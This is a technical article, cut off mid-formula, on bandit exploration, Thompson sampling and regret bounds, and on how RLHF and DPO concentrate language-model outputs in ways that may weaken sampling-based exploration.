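# Does preference tuning stop language-model agents from exploring by sampling?

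## Exploration, Thompson sampling and language models as samplers

In statistics and reinforcement learning, exploration means taking an action to learn from it, while giving up some immediate reward. An agent that never explores can settle on a mediocre option because it knows too little about a better one. Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, is one of the oldest ways to explore. The agent chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on its uncertainty. Large language models also choose at random, drawing one word fragment after another from a probability distribution, and developers now use them as agents that act, observe a result and act again. Some theoretical work treats this randomness as a form of Thompson sampling, but that may no longer hold after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

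### The bandit problem

The simplest setting for studying exploration is the multi-armed bandit. An agent faces $K$ options, or arms, for $N$ rounds. In each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. In the Bernoulli version, arm $a$ gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability $\mu_a$, which the agent does not know, and 0 otherwise. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a website choosing which banner advertisement to show. Each advertisement is an arm, a click is a reward, and the website gets no data on the advertisements it doesn't show.

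Regret is the reward an agent loses by not always picking the best arm. If $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best arm and $a_t$ the arm picked in round $t$, then

$$\text{Regret}(N)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right).$$

An agent that keeps picking bad arms at a steady rate has linear regret, meaning that its loss per round does not approach zero as it would under a good algorithm. Guarantees for Thompson sampling usually concern Bayesian regret, which averages regret over a prior distribution of possible environments.

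A greedy agent always takes the arm with the best record so far. Russo and colleagues show how this can fail with three arms that give a reward with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose the agent tries the worst arm first and gets two rewards. It keeps choosing that arm because its estimate for each untried arm is still 0.5. Its estimate for the worst arm then drifts down to 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the agent never tries the better arms. A run in which the agent never picks the best arm again after some round is called a suffix failure. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this is on a five-armed bandit where the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. In 48% of 1,000 runs, the greedy agent never chose the best arm in the second half of 100 rounds, compared with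 1% for Thompson sampling.

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest fix. With probability $\epsilon$ the agent picks an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise it acts greedily. This prevents permanent lock-in, but with a constant $\epsilon$ the loss from exploring never falls. On the five-armed bandit above, an agent with $\epsilon=0.1$ that has already identified the best arm still picks a worse one in 8% of rounds and loses 0.016 per round on average. Letting $\epsilon$ depend on the number of rounds helps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that the best such setting gives regret of order $N^{2/3}$.

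The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) adds a bonus for ignorance. It gives each arm the index

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{C/n_a},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n_a$ the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $C$ a quantity that in theory grows with $\log N$. The agent picks the arm with the highest index. A rarely tried arm has a large bonus, so the agent returns to it until the data justify leaving it alone. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the regret of UCB is of order $\sqrt{KN}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible in the worst case. Thompson sampling comes close to the same rate.

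### One round of Thompson sampling by hand

Suppose an agent is choosing between two Bernoulli arms. Arm A has succeeded on three of its four pulls, and arm B has failed on its only pull. The agent starts with a uniform prior over each arm's success rate, which is the Beta(1, 1) distribution. Each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second, so the posterior for A is Beta(4, 2), with mean 2/3, and the posterior for B is Beta(1, 2), with mean 1/3.

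Thompson sampling now draws one success rate from each posterior. If the draws are 0.58 for A and 0.64 for B, the agent acts as if these were the true rates and pulls B. If the pull succeeds, B's posterior becomes Beta(2, 2) and A's stays the same. The agent then draws again from both posteriors in the next round.

How often does B win the draw? The chance that a draw from Beta(1, 2) exceeds $x$ is $(1-x)^2$. Averaging this over A's posterior gives

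$$P(\theta_B>\theta_A)=E\left[(1-\theta_A)^2\right]=\frac{2\cdot 3}{6\cdot 7}=\frac17 .$$

The agent's 1/7 chance of picking B is also the probability, given the five observations, that B is the better arm. The two are equal because the agent draws its hypothetical rates from the distribution that describes its beliefs about the true rates. In general, Thompson sampling picks each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. These probabilities change with each result. If B succeeds, its chance of being picked in the next round rises from 1/7 to 2/7, and if B fails, it drops to 1/14.

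The other algorithms treat the same record differently. A greedy agent pulls A. Epsilon-greedy with $\epsilon=0.1$ pulls B with probability 1/20, and would do so even after B had failed a thousand times. UCB with $C=1$, the value Krishnamurthy and colleagues use, pulls A for now because its index is 1.25 against 1.0 for B. If A's average holds, UCB returns to B once A has had more than sixteen pulls.

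### Two kinds of randomness

The agent doesn't know $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. This uncertainty about the environment is called epistemic uncertainty, and data remove it. But even an agent that knows an arm pays two times in three can't be sure whether the next pull will pay, because each payout is random.

Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two, since Thompson sampling draws a plausible success *rate*, not a plausible *outcome*. An agent could instead simulate one payout from each of the arms above, pick the arm with the higher payout, and toss a coin to break ties. With the present posteriors, it would pull B one time in three, while Thompson sampling would pull B one time in seven. If the true rates are 1/3 for B and 2/3 for the other arm, then after ten thousand pulls of each, Thompson sampling almost never pulls B, but the payout simulator still pulls it in a third of rounds,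 so its regret grows linearly.

Directed exploration favours options the agent is uncertain about, whereas undirected noise ignores uncertainty. Russo and colleagues illustrate the difference with three arms. An agent has pulled the first two a thousand times each, for 600 and 400 rewards, and the third only five times, for two rewards. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, but the third might be better. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy divides its random picks equally among the arms, so the second gets as many of them as the third. UCB's exploration is directed, but it involves no randomness once ties are settled. Random choices are therefore not necessary for good exploration, nor are they evidence of it on their own.

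### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To turn it into a bandit agent, a program writes the problem and the record so far into the prompt. In the basic version by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the prompt describes a room with five coloured buttons, each with a fixed but unknown chance of a reward. It also lists the buttons pressed so far with their results, and asks for the next colour. The model generates an answer, and the program reads the colour from it, draws a reward, adds the result to the record and sends the longer prompt back. The model's weights stay fixed, so any learning is a response to the growing prompt.

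Often the model first writes out some reasoning and then names its choice. The action distribution, the probabilities with which the agent ends up taking each action, then sums over all the reasoning texts it might have written:

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_z p(z\mid h)\,p(a\mid h,z),$$

where $h$ is the prompt with its history and $z$ a reasoning text. Even if every $z$ makes the final choice practically certain, the action can vary from one run to the next, because $z$ itself varies.

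The token probabilities come from scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/T)} .$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a number the user can set. At $T=1$ the formula returns the distribution the model learned in training. Any other positive value raises each of those probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At $T=0$, by convention, the program always picks the most likely token.

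Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i .$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Suppose a model answers the two-armed problem above with a single token, "A" or "B", and at $T=1$ its probabilities are 6/7 and 1/7, as Thompson sampling requires. The entropy is then 0.59 bits. At $T=0.5$ the probabilities become 36/37 and 1/37 and the entropy falls to 0.18 bits, so the agent is close to greedy. At $T=2$ the probability of "B" rises to 0.29 and the entropy to 0.87 bits, close to the maximum of one bit.

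Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran their agents at temperatures of 0 and 1. At 0 the model's answers are deterministic, so any exploration has to come from how the model responds to the record, much as in UCB. At 1 the text is sampled randomly, but they point out that this may or may not make the choice of arm random.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text. Training adjusts its weights to make each actual next token in a very large collection of documents more probable. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, which is one reason to take them seriously as probabilities.

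Instruction tuning continues training on a smaller set of requests paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the tokens now come from the kind of answers an assistant should give.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that score highly, rather than to predict text. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Each response is scored separately, so the score doesn't reward the model for giving different answers in the right proportions.

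Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference. The term "preference tuning" covers both RLHF and DPO.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a capable model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, that would explain the prompt, and then predicts accordingly:

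$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}).$$

The second factor is a posterior over concepts, which the model never computes as a separate step. If the model has learned the distribution of its training text, and that text came from many different concepts, its next-token probabilities are already averaged over those concepts, weighted by the posterior.

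This picture has narrower support than the formula suggests. Xie and colleagues prove their result for artificial training text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, a simple statistical model of sequences, and they assume that the language model fits this text exactly. Their experiments use a small synthetic dataset. Their proof concerns only the model's most probable answer, so it does not show whether the *spread* of sampled answers matches a posterior. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also describes the earlier work on the Bayesian account as set in toy domains, and aims to extend the account to large models in practical use.

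Drawing an output from the averaged distribution is equivalent to drawing a concept from the posterior and then drawing an output that fits that concept. If the account holds for a bandit prompt, with a hypothesis about the arms as the concept and the best arm under that hypothesis as the output, then sampling a single token carries out a full round of Thompson sampling.

The condition on the output is hard to meet because the model has to predict the *best* action, and ordinary text mostly records what people actually did. A model that imitates a typical gambler reproduces the gambler's inconsistency as well as his uncertainty, and more data on the arms would not remove the inconsistency. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, met the condition by training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on many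 simulated bandits. Each time, they gave it a record of pulls and rewards and, as the correct answer, the arm that really was best. The ideal prediction is then the posterior probability that each arm is best, so sampling an arm from the prediction is Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues derive regret bounds from this under further assumptions. In their tests with five arms, the model matched UCB and Thompson sampling when it sampled its actions.

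Preference tuning could distort the probabilities with which a model samples actions. Suppose a base model gave arm B its correct probability of 1/7, and tuning then squared and rescaled the probabilities, as a temperature of 0.5 would. The model would then pull B only once in 37 pulls on average. It might still rank the arms as well as before, and have the same information about them, but its samples would no longer be draws from the posterior. Lee and colleagues trained their own network from scratch and left the implications for instruction-tuned models for future work.

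## What the regret guarantees require, and what over-sharp sampling costs

Lee and colleagues proved a regret bound for their network trained on simulated bandits. The main assumption is that, for every record of pulls and rewards, the trained network gives each arm exactly the posterior probability that it is best. The known regret bounds for posterior sampling then apply to the network. If no task is more than $C$ times as likely at test time as in training, the expected regret over $N$ rounds of a $K$-armed bandit is at most of order $C\sqrt{KN}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for an agent that samples from the network's probabilities. Lee and colleagues take the top arm only when the network gets a fixed record and has no further chance to learn.

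Lee and colleagues show that the error in the match vanishes as the number of training examples grows, provided that training finds the best possible network. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) note that this guarantee and a related one by Lin and colleagues rest on idealised conditions such as infinite training data. Their own networks failed their tests for posterior sampling.

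The proof also requires that each action in a training record depend only on what the record already contains, not on private knowledge of the task. Ordinary text often breaks this rule, because people act on things they don't write down. A model trained on such text would learn to treat past choices as evidence about which arm is good, which is a mistake when the past choices in the prompt are the model's own.

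### Where a sharper distribution breaks the proof

The regret bound for posterior sampling depends on one equality. Let $h$ be the history so far, and let $U(a)$ be an upper confidence bound for arm $a$, computed from $h$. The expected loss in the next round splits into three parts:

$$E[\mu_{a^*}-\mu_{a_t}\mid h]=E[\mu_{a^*}-U(a^*)\mid h]+E[U(a_t)-\mu_{a_t}\mid h]+\big(E[U(a^*)\mid h]-E[U(a_t)\mid h]\big).$$

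The first part is at most about zero, because $U$ rarely underestimates an arm. The second part is the width of the confidence bound for the arm the agent pulls, which shrinks each time the agent pulls that arm. Its sum over rounds gives the $\sqrt{KN}$ rate up to logarithms. The third part is exactly zero under Thompson sampling, because the pulled arm $a_t$ and the unknown best arm $a^*$ have the same distribution given the history.

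With a sharpened distribution, the third part no longer vanishes. Suppose arm A is best with probability 0.8 and has an upper bound of 0.65, while the less familiar arm B is best with probability 0.2 and has an upper bound of 0.9. The average of $U$ over the posterior is 0.70. If an agent picks A almost every time, the average of $U$ over its choices is about 0.65, which leaves a gap of about 0.05 per round that the proof doesn't cover. Pulling A more often doesn't remove this gap, because the large upper bound belongs to B.

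A sharpened network would also do worse on its own training loss. The expected loss in excess of the minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior $\pi$ to the network's distribution $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,q)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)} .$$

Raising the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 to the fifth power and rescaling them gives 0.999 and 0.001, which results in an excess loss of 0.89 nats (units of entropy based on the natural logarithm). A guarantee that depends on low prediction loss therefore applies to the network as originally trained, and doesn't carry over if later training sharpens it.

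### Greedy choice can cost linear regret

An agent can have low regret without meeting the conditions of a particular proof, so the missing term doesn't prove that regret is high. For a fully greedy agent, however, a two-armed example shows that regret can be high.

Let the arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The agent pulls each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the higher average reward. The better arm fails on its first pull with probability 0.4, and the worse arm succeeds with probability 0.4, so both happen with probability 0.16. In that case the better arm has an average of 0. The worse arm has at least one success, so its average stays above 0 however many failures follow. The agent never returns to the better arm and loses 0.2 in every later round. Counting the 0.2 lost on the one forced pull of the worse arm,

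$$E[\text{Regret}(N)]\;\ge\;0.2+0.16\times0.2\,(N-2)=0.2+0.032\,(N-2).$$

Over 10,000 rounds, this comes to at least 320. The bound is linear in $N$ and covers only one of the ways the agent can lock in.

A greedy agent with a sensible prior does somewhat better. If it starts from a uniform prior on each arm's rate and follows posterior means, its estimates after the same two results are 1/3 for the better arm and 2/3 for the worse one. It switches only if the worse arm's estimate falls below 1/3, which requires the failures to exceed twice the successes by at least two. The probability that this ever happens, from a random-walk calculation, is 0.46. With probability 0.54 the agent stays on the worse arm permanently, so the expected loss is still at least 0.017 per round.

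After the same two results, Thompson sampling picks the better arm with probability 1/6. If an agent raised its action probabilities to the fifth power and renormalized them, the chance would be 1/3,126. The lock-in argument doesn't apply because this chance is above zero, but in a run of a few hundred rounds the agent would usually look the same as a greedy one.

### The price of sharpening actions and beliefs

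Sharpening can act on the probabilities of actions or on the beliefs behind them, and the costs differ. Take an arm with posterior probability 0.2 of being the best of two. Thompson sampling tries it about once every 5 rounds. Raising the action probabilities to a power $\beta$ and rescaling gives

$$\frac{0.2^\beta}{0.2^\beta+0.8^\beta}=\frac{1}{1+4^\beta},$$

which for $\beta=5$ is 1/1,025.

Suppose the agent's belief about the difference between the two arms is Gaussian. If one arm has probability 0.2 of being the better one, the mean of this belief is 0.84 standard deviations from zero, on the side that favors the other arm. Raising a Gaussian density to the power $\beta$ leaves its mean unchanged and divides its variance by $\beta$. At $\beta=5$ the mean is $0.84\times\sqrt5=1.88$ standard deviations from zero, so an agent that samples from the sharpened belief picks the less likely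 arm with probability 0.03. With a flat prior, raising the density to the fifth power is equivalent to counting every observation five times.

| Power | Chance of trying the arm, sharpened actions | Rounds per try | Chance of trying the arm, sharpened Gaussian belief | Rounds per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 17 | 0.117 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.00098 | 1,025 | 0.030 | 33 |
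| 10 | 0.00000095 | about 1 million | 0.0039 | 257 |

The waiting times assume that the agent already knows the favoured arm well, so pulling it again barely changes the odds. At the fifth power, the probability that the agent tries the other arm at least once in 100 rounds is 0.95 with sharpened beliefs and 0.09 with sharpened actions. If the other arm yields 0.2 more per pull, the expected loss before the first try is 0.8 under Thompson sampling, 6.5 with sharpened beliefs and 205 with sharpened actions. The total loss is higher in each case because one try rarely shows which arm is better.

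Sharpening an agent's beliefs isn't always milder than sharpening its action probabilities, though. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.4 to a single hypothesis under which A is best, and 0.1 to each of six hypotheses under which B is best. B then has a 0.6 probability of being best. Raising the action probabilities to the fifth power and renormalizing increases the chance of choosing B to 0.88. Doing the same to the hypothesis probabilities reduces it to 0.006, because each 0.1 shrinks proportionally far more than the 0.4 does, so the agent almost always pulls A, the arm that is probably worse.

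Both kinds of sharpening are possible in a language model. When a model names an arm in a single token, sharpening acts directly on the action probabilities. When it first writes an estimate for each arm and then follows those estimates, sharpening acts on something closer to a belief. The action distribution then depends on how probability is divided among the texts that lead to each arm, not only on the exponent.

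### Small errors in the posterior

Raising probabilities to a power is only one way to misrepresent a posterior. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) asked whether regret stays sublinear, meaning that the average loss per round goes to zero, when an agent samples from a distribution $q$ that stays within a fixed error of the true posterior $\pi$. They measured the error with the $\alpha$-divergence, a family that includes both directions of the KL divergence. The forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,q)$, corresponds to $\alpha=1$ and is infinite if $q$ rules out an arm that might be best. The reverse direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)$, corresponds to $\alpha=0$ and penalises this much less. For a greedy agent that always picks an arm with posterior probability 0.8, it is only $\ln(1/0.8)\approx 0.22$ nats.

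For any $\alpha$ below 1, Phan and colleagues constructed an agent whose error stays within a constant bound but whose regret is still linear. The agent samples from the posterior restricted to hypotheses under which arm 2 is better, so it always pulls arm 2, even though arm 1 is actually better. The prior makes arm 2's mean independent of the difference between the arms' means, so pulling arm 2 gives no information about which arm is better. The posterior probability that arm 2 is better therefore stays at its starting value $z$, and the reverse KL error stays at $\ln(1/z)$.

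This theorem is narrower than the phrase "a small error causes linear regret" suggests. To keep the error at 0.01 nats, $z$ has to be 0.99, so the prior must strongly favour the wrong arm. The independence condition is also unusual because it fails in the standard bandit where the agent has independent beliefs about each arm. The greedy example above needs neither condition, but its agent ignores its uncertainty entirely.

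Exploring too much can also increase regret. For any $\alpha$ above 0, Phan and colleagues moved a little probability from the better arm to the worse one in every round. A constant forward KL error of 0.01 nats allows the agent to pull the worse arm in about 1% of rounds forever. Forward KL is the excess training loss, so a small average excess loss doesn't guarantee sublinear regret unless the error shrinks as the record grows. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) starts from the same negative result, that a bound on one $\alpha$-divergence is not enough.

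Forced exploration fixes the first kind of error but not the second. Phan and colleagues analyse an agent that picks an arm uniformly at random with probability $p_t$ in round $t$, and otherwise samples from its approximate distribution. If $p_t$ falls to zero while the sum of the $p_t$ grows without limit, as with $p_t=1/t$, regret is sublinear for any $\alpha\le0$ and any constant error. The forced pulls supply enough data for the posterior to concentrate on the best arm. The agent's samples must then concentrate on that arm too, because its reverse KL error would grow without bound if it kept giving a fixed probability to a worse one.

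This result covers power sharpening, in which an agent computes the correct posterior probabilities for $K$ arms and then raises them to a power above 1. The reverse KL error grows with the power but never exceeds $\ln(1/\pi_{\max})$, where $\pi_{\max}$ is the largest of the posterior probabilities. Since $\pi_{\max}$ is at least $1/K$, the error is at most $\ln K$. A sharpened or even fully greedy agent therefore gets sublinear regret from forced exploration at rate $1/t$, provided that its posterior is correct. However, the theorem doesn't bound how quickly average regret falls. With exploration at rate $1/t$, the agent makes about ten forced choices in 10,000 rounds, spread across all the arms.

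With Gaussian rewards and independent Gaussian priors, an agent with a fixed, finite power does not have linear regret, even without forced exploration. Phan and colleagues use an earlier result by Daniel Russo and others: if an arm's chances of being pulled add up to a finite total over all rounds, the posterior probability that this arm is best stays above some positive number. The sharpened probability would then also stay above a positive number, so the chances could not add up to a finite total. The agent must therefore pull every arm infinitely often, and it eventually learns which is best. Sharpening slows this learning. In the table above, the wait per try is a thousand rounds at the fifth power and a million at the tenth, and an agent that stops before then gets no benefit from the guarantee.

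Phan and colleagues also simulated an over-narrow belief. Two arms had mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, with Gaussian noise, and prior means of 0.1 and 0.9, so the prior favoured the worse arm. One agent sampled from the posterior with its standard deviation multiplied by 0.3, which is equivalent to raising the density to about the eleventh power. Another agent used a multiplier of 4.5. Over 100 rounds and 1,000 repetitions, both had higher regret than exact Thompson sampling, and the narrow agent mostly pulled the worse arm.

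Two further runs tested how much of the harm came from poor choices and how much from poor data. The narrow agent's regret fell markedly when it chose arms using a posterior that exact Thompson sampling had updated. When exact Thompson sampling chose arms using the narrow agent's data, its regret was close to the narrow agent's. Most of the harm therefore came from the data the narrow agent failed to collect. Forced exploration at rate $1/t$ lowered the narrow agent's regret but did not help the wide agent, which already had enough data.

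### When less exploration does no harm

Thompson sampling isn't optimal in every setting, and experiments have sometimes favoured a sharper version. Chapelle and Li tested one in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011), using ten Bernoulli arms, one with a reward probability of 0.5 and the rest with 0.48. They divided both parameters of each arm's Beta posterior by a factor, which leaves the mean unchanged. With a factor of 0.5 each observation counts about twice, and with 0.25 about four times, so these factors sharpen the posterior by powers of roughly 2 and 4.

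The narrower posteriors often gave lower regret, but in some of the 1,000 runs the regret was very large. Average regret was lower than ordinary Thompson sampling's at first and higher in the long run. Committing early to a wrong arm adds only 0.02 to the regret each round, but an agent that never left it would accumulate a regret of 200,000 over the full ten million rounds. Whether narrower posteriors are worth using depends on the length of the run and how much a rare bad run matters.

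Chapelle and Li saw a similar pattern in a test of display advertising with real users' contexts, real advertisements and simulated clicks. Multiplying the posterior's standard deviations by 0.5 lowered regret slightly, from 3.81% to 3.72%, but multiplying them by 0.25 raised it to 4.45%. Regret was 5.00% for pure exploitation and 31.95% for random choice. Chapelle and Li suggest that exploitation did so well because the context kept changing. A new user or page can make a different advertisement look best, so even a greedy rule tries many of them. A bandit prompt with the same five buttons in every round lacks this changing context.

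Flattened beliefs have firmer theoretical support than sharpened ones. *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2023) flattens beliefs by raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which gives each observation less than full weight. It proves that regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KN\log K}$ for a wide class of priors and rewards. The proof doesn't extend to powers above 1 or, as it stands, to ordinary Thompson sampling. In the paper's experiments, when the main danger was committing to a close competitor, the worst runs were less severe with moderate flattening than with ordinary Thompson sampling. This agrees with Chapelle and Li's finding that sharpening makes extreme losses more common.

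The strongest result in favour of less exploration comes from Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Thompson Sampling with Less Exploration is Fast and Optimal*. Their agent follows the observed averages most of the time and makes an ordinary Thompson draw only with probability $\epsilon$. For any $\epsilon$ between $1/K$ and 1, and for four common types of reward, including Bernoulli and Gaussian, they proved a worst-case regret of order

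$$\sqrt{KN\log(eK\epsilon)} ,$$

leaving aside a constant for the scale of the rewards and a term that doesn't grow with $N$. At $\epsilon=1$, which is ordinary Thompson sampling, the bound contains an extra factor of about $\sqrt{\log K}$. At $\epsilon=1/K$ this factor disappears and the rate is the best possible. As the number of rounds grows, regret also approaches the lowest level that any algorithm can reach on a given bandit. In simulations with 10 and 50 arms over 10,000 rounds, the agent with $\epsilon=1/K$ had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling for all four types of reward.

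An agent can therefore be greedy in nine rounds out of ten and lose nothing. Its remaining draws come from the full, unsharpened posterior, so the chance of trying any arm other than the current favourite is multiplied by the same $\epsilon$, however likely or unlikely that arm is to be the best. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the agent tries an arm with posterior probability 0.2 about once in 50 rounds and an arm with probability 0.01 about once in 1,000. An agent that instead raises the action probabilities to the fifth power, with two arms, tries them about once in 1,000 rounds and once in 9.5 billion. The best arm can easily sink to a posterior probability of 0.01 after a few unlucky pulls. Jin and colleagues' agent tries it again within a run of ordinary length, while the sharpened agent in practice never does.

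## How preference tuning concentrates a model's outputs

The examples so far used an assumed amount of sharpening. In preference tuning, the training objective determines this amount by trading off a reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, a language model maximises its expected reward by always giving the one response with the highest reward. This would hold even if training had tried every possible response and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which reward maximisation made models less fluent and less varied.

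### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the tuned model writes the complete response $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ the probability under the reference policy (the model before preference tuning), and $r(y)$ the reward model's score. RLHF maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, not an exponent as in the sharpening examples above. A small $\beta$ lets the model move far from the reference for a small gain in reward. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

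$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)} .$$

The denominator becomes a probability distribution after division by its sum over all responses, $Z$. Let

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. At $\beta=0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor of $e^5\approx148$.

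The penalty does little to stop this. It is a reverse KL divergence, which is large when the tuned model writes things the reference would almost never write. It is small when the tuned model only drops some of the reference's answers, as with the greedy agent above. If the reference divides its probability 0.8 to 0.2 between two answers, the penalty for always giving the first is only $0.1\times0.22=0.022$ units of reward at $\beta=0.1$. Always giving the first answer therefore beats keeping the reference mixture if the first scores at least about 0.11 more than the second.

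If the penalty were the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\pi)$, the optimal policy would be $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and whose scores differ by 0.405, the lower-scoring one would have a probability of 11% at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 1.7% under the usual penalty.

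### From a 60 to 40 preference to 98%

A score difference of 0.405 corresponds to a preference of 60 to 40. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share $p$ of comparisons that $y$ wins against $y'$ depends only on the difference in their scores:

$$p=\frac{\exp(r(y))}{\exp(r(y))+\exp(r(y'))} .$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, insert this into the optimum. With two possible responses, $\pi^*(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, or in terms of odds,

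$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO has the same optimum. If the reference model favours neither answer, a 60 to 40 preference at $\beta=0.1$ gives the preferred answer odds of $1.5^{10}\approx57.7$, so the tuned model chooses it 98.3% of the time. An 80 to 20 preference raises this to 99.9999%. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1. At $\beta=0.01$, even a 51 to 49 preference gives 98%.

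They also extend the result to more than two responses, where $p$ becomes the share of people who like a response best. In one example, four answers to a survey question on reducing income inequality have 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. At $\beta=0.1$ and with a neutral reference, the model would give the first answer more than 99.99% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, while Korbak and colleagues credit the same penalty with preserving diversity. They reach different conclusions because Korbak and colleagues compare the penalty with reward maximisation alone, whereas Slocum and colleagues compare it with the raters' actual preferences. The penalty keeps some probability on every response the reference model could give, which reward maximisation alone does not, but it still preserves far less diversity than the raters' preferences call for.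 Slocum and colleagues trace this shortfall to the use of one number, $\beta$, to set both how strongly the penalty rewards entropy and how strongly it pulls the model towards the reference. Raising $\beta$ to get more varied output therefore also makes the model learn less from the raters.

Some of this concentration may be useful. Slocum and colleagues used a preference dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they suggest that much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, amplifying the majority preference averages the errors out, as a vote would. But the formula applies in the same way to a posterior probability of 1/7, which isn't random error.

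In the two-outcome result, tuning shifts probability towards the answer raters prefer, which is different from raising the reference probabilities to a power. Suppose the reference model chooses between arms A and B with the Thompson probabilities from the earlier example, 6/7 and 1/7. If raters prefer the answer "A" by 60 to 40, because A has the better record, tuning at $\beta=0.1$ reduces the chance of B to 1/347. If they prefer "B" by 60 to 40, perhaps because trying the neglected arm looks thoughtful, B's chance rises to 91%. If they are indifferent, the probabilities don't change.

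When the agent reasons before it chooses, the reward applies to the whole text, so the quality of the prose can change the choice of arm even if raters have no preference between the arms. Suppose 5% of the reference model's texts that end in B score 0.5 higher than all its other texts because they are better written. At $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies B's total weight by $0.95+0.05\times148\approx8.4$, which raises the probability of choosing B from 14% to 58%.

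All these figures assume that training reaches the exact optimum and that the reward model fits the raters' preferences perfectly. Real training stops earlier, and its result also depends on how the reward model generalises to prompts no rater saw. Few raters are likely to have compared answers to a bandit prompt.

### Raters who prefer likely text

Raters who are indifferent between responses leave the reference probabilities unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters are seldom indifferent in this sense, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

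$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+w\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\epsilon ,$$

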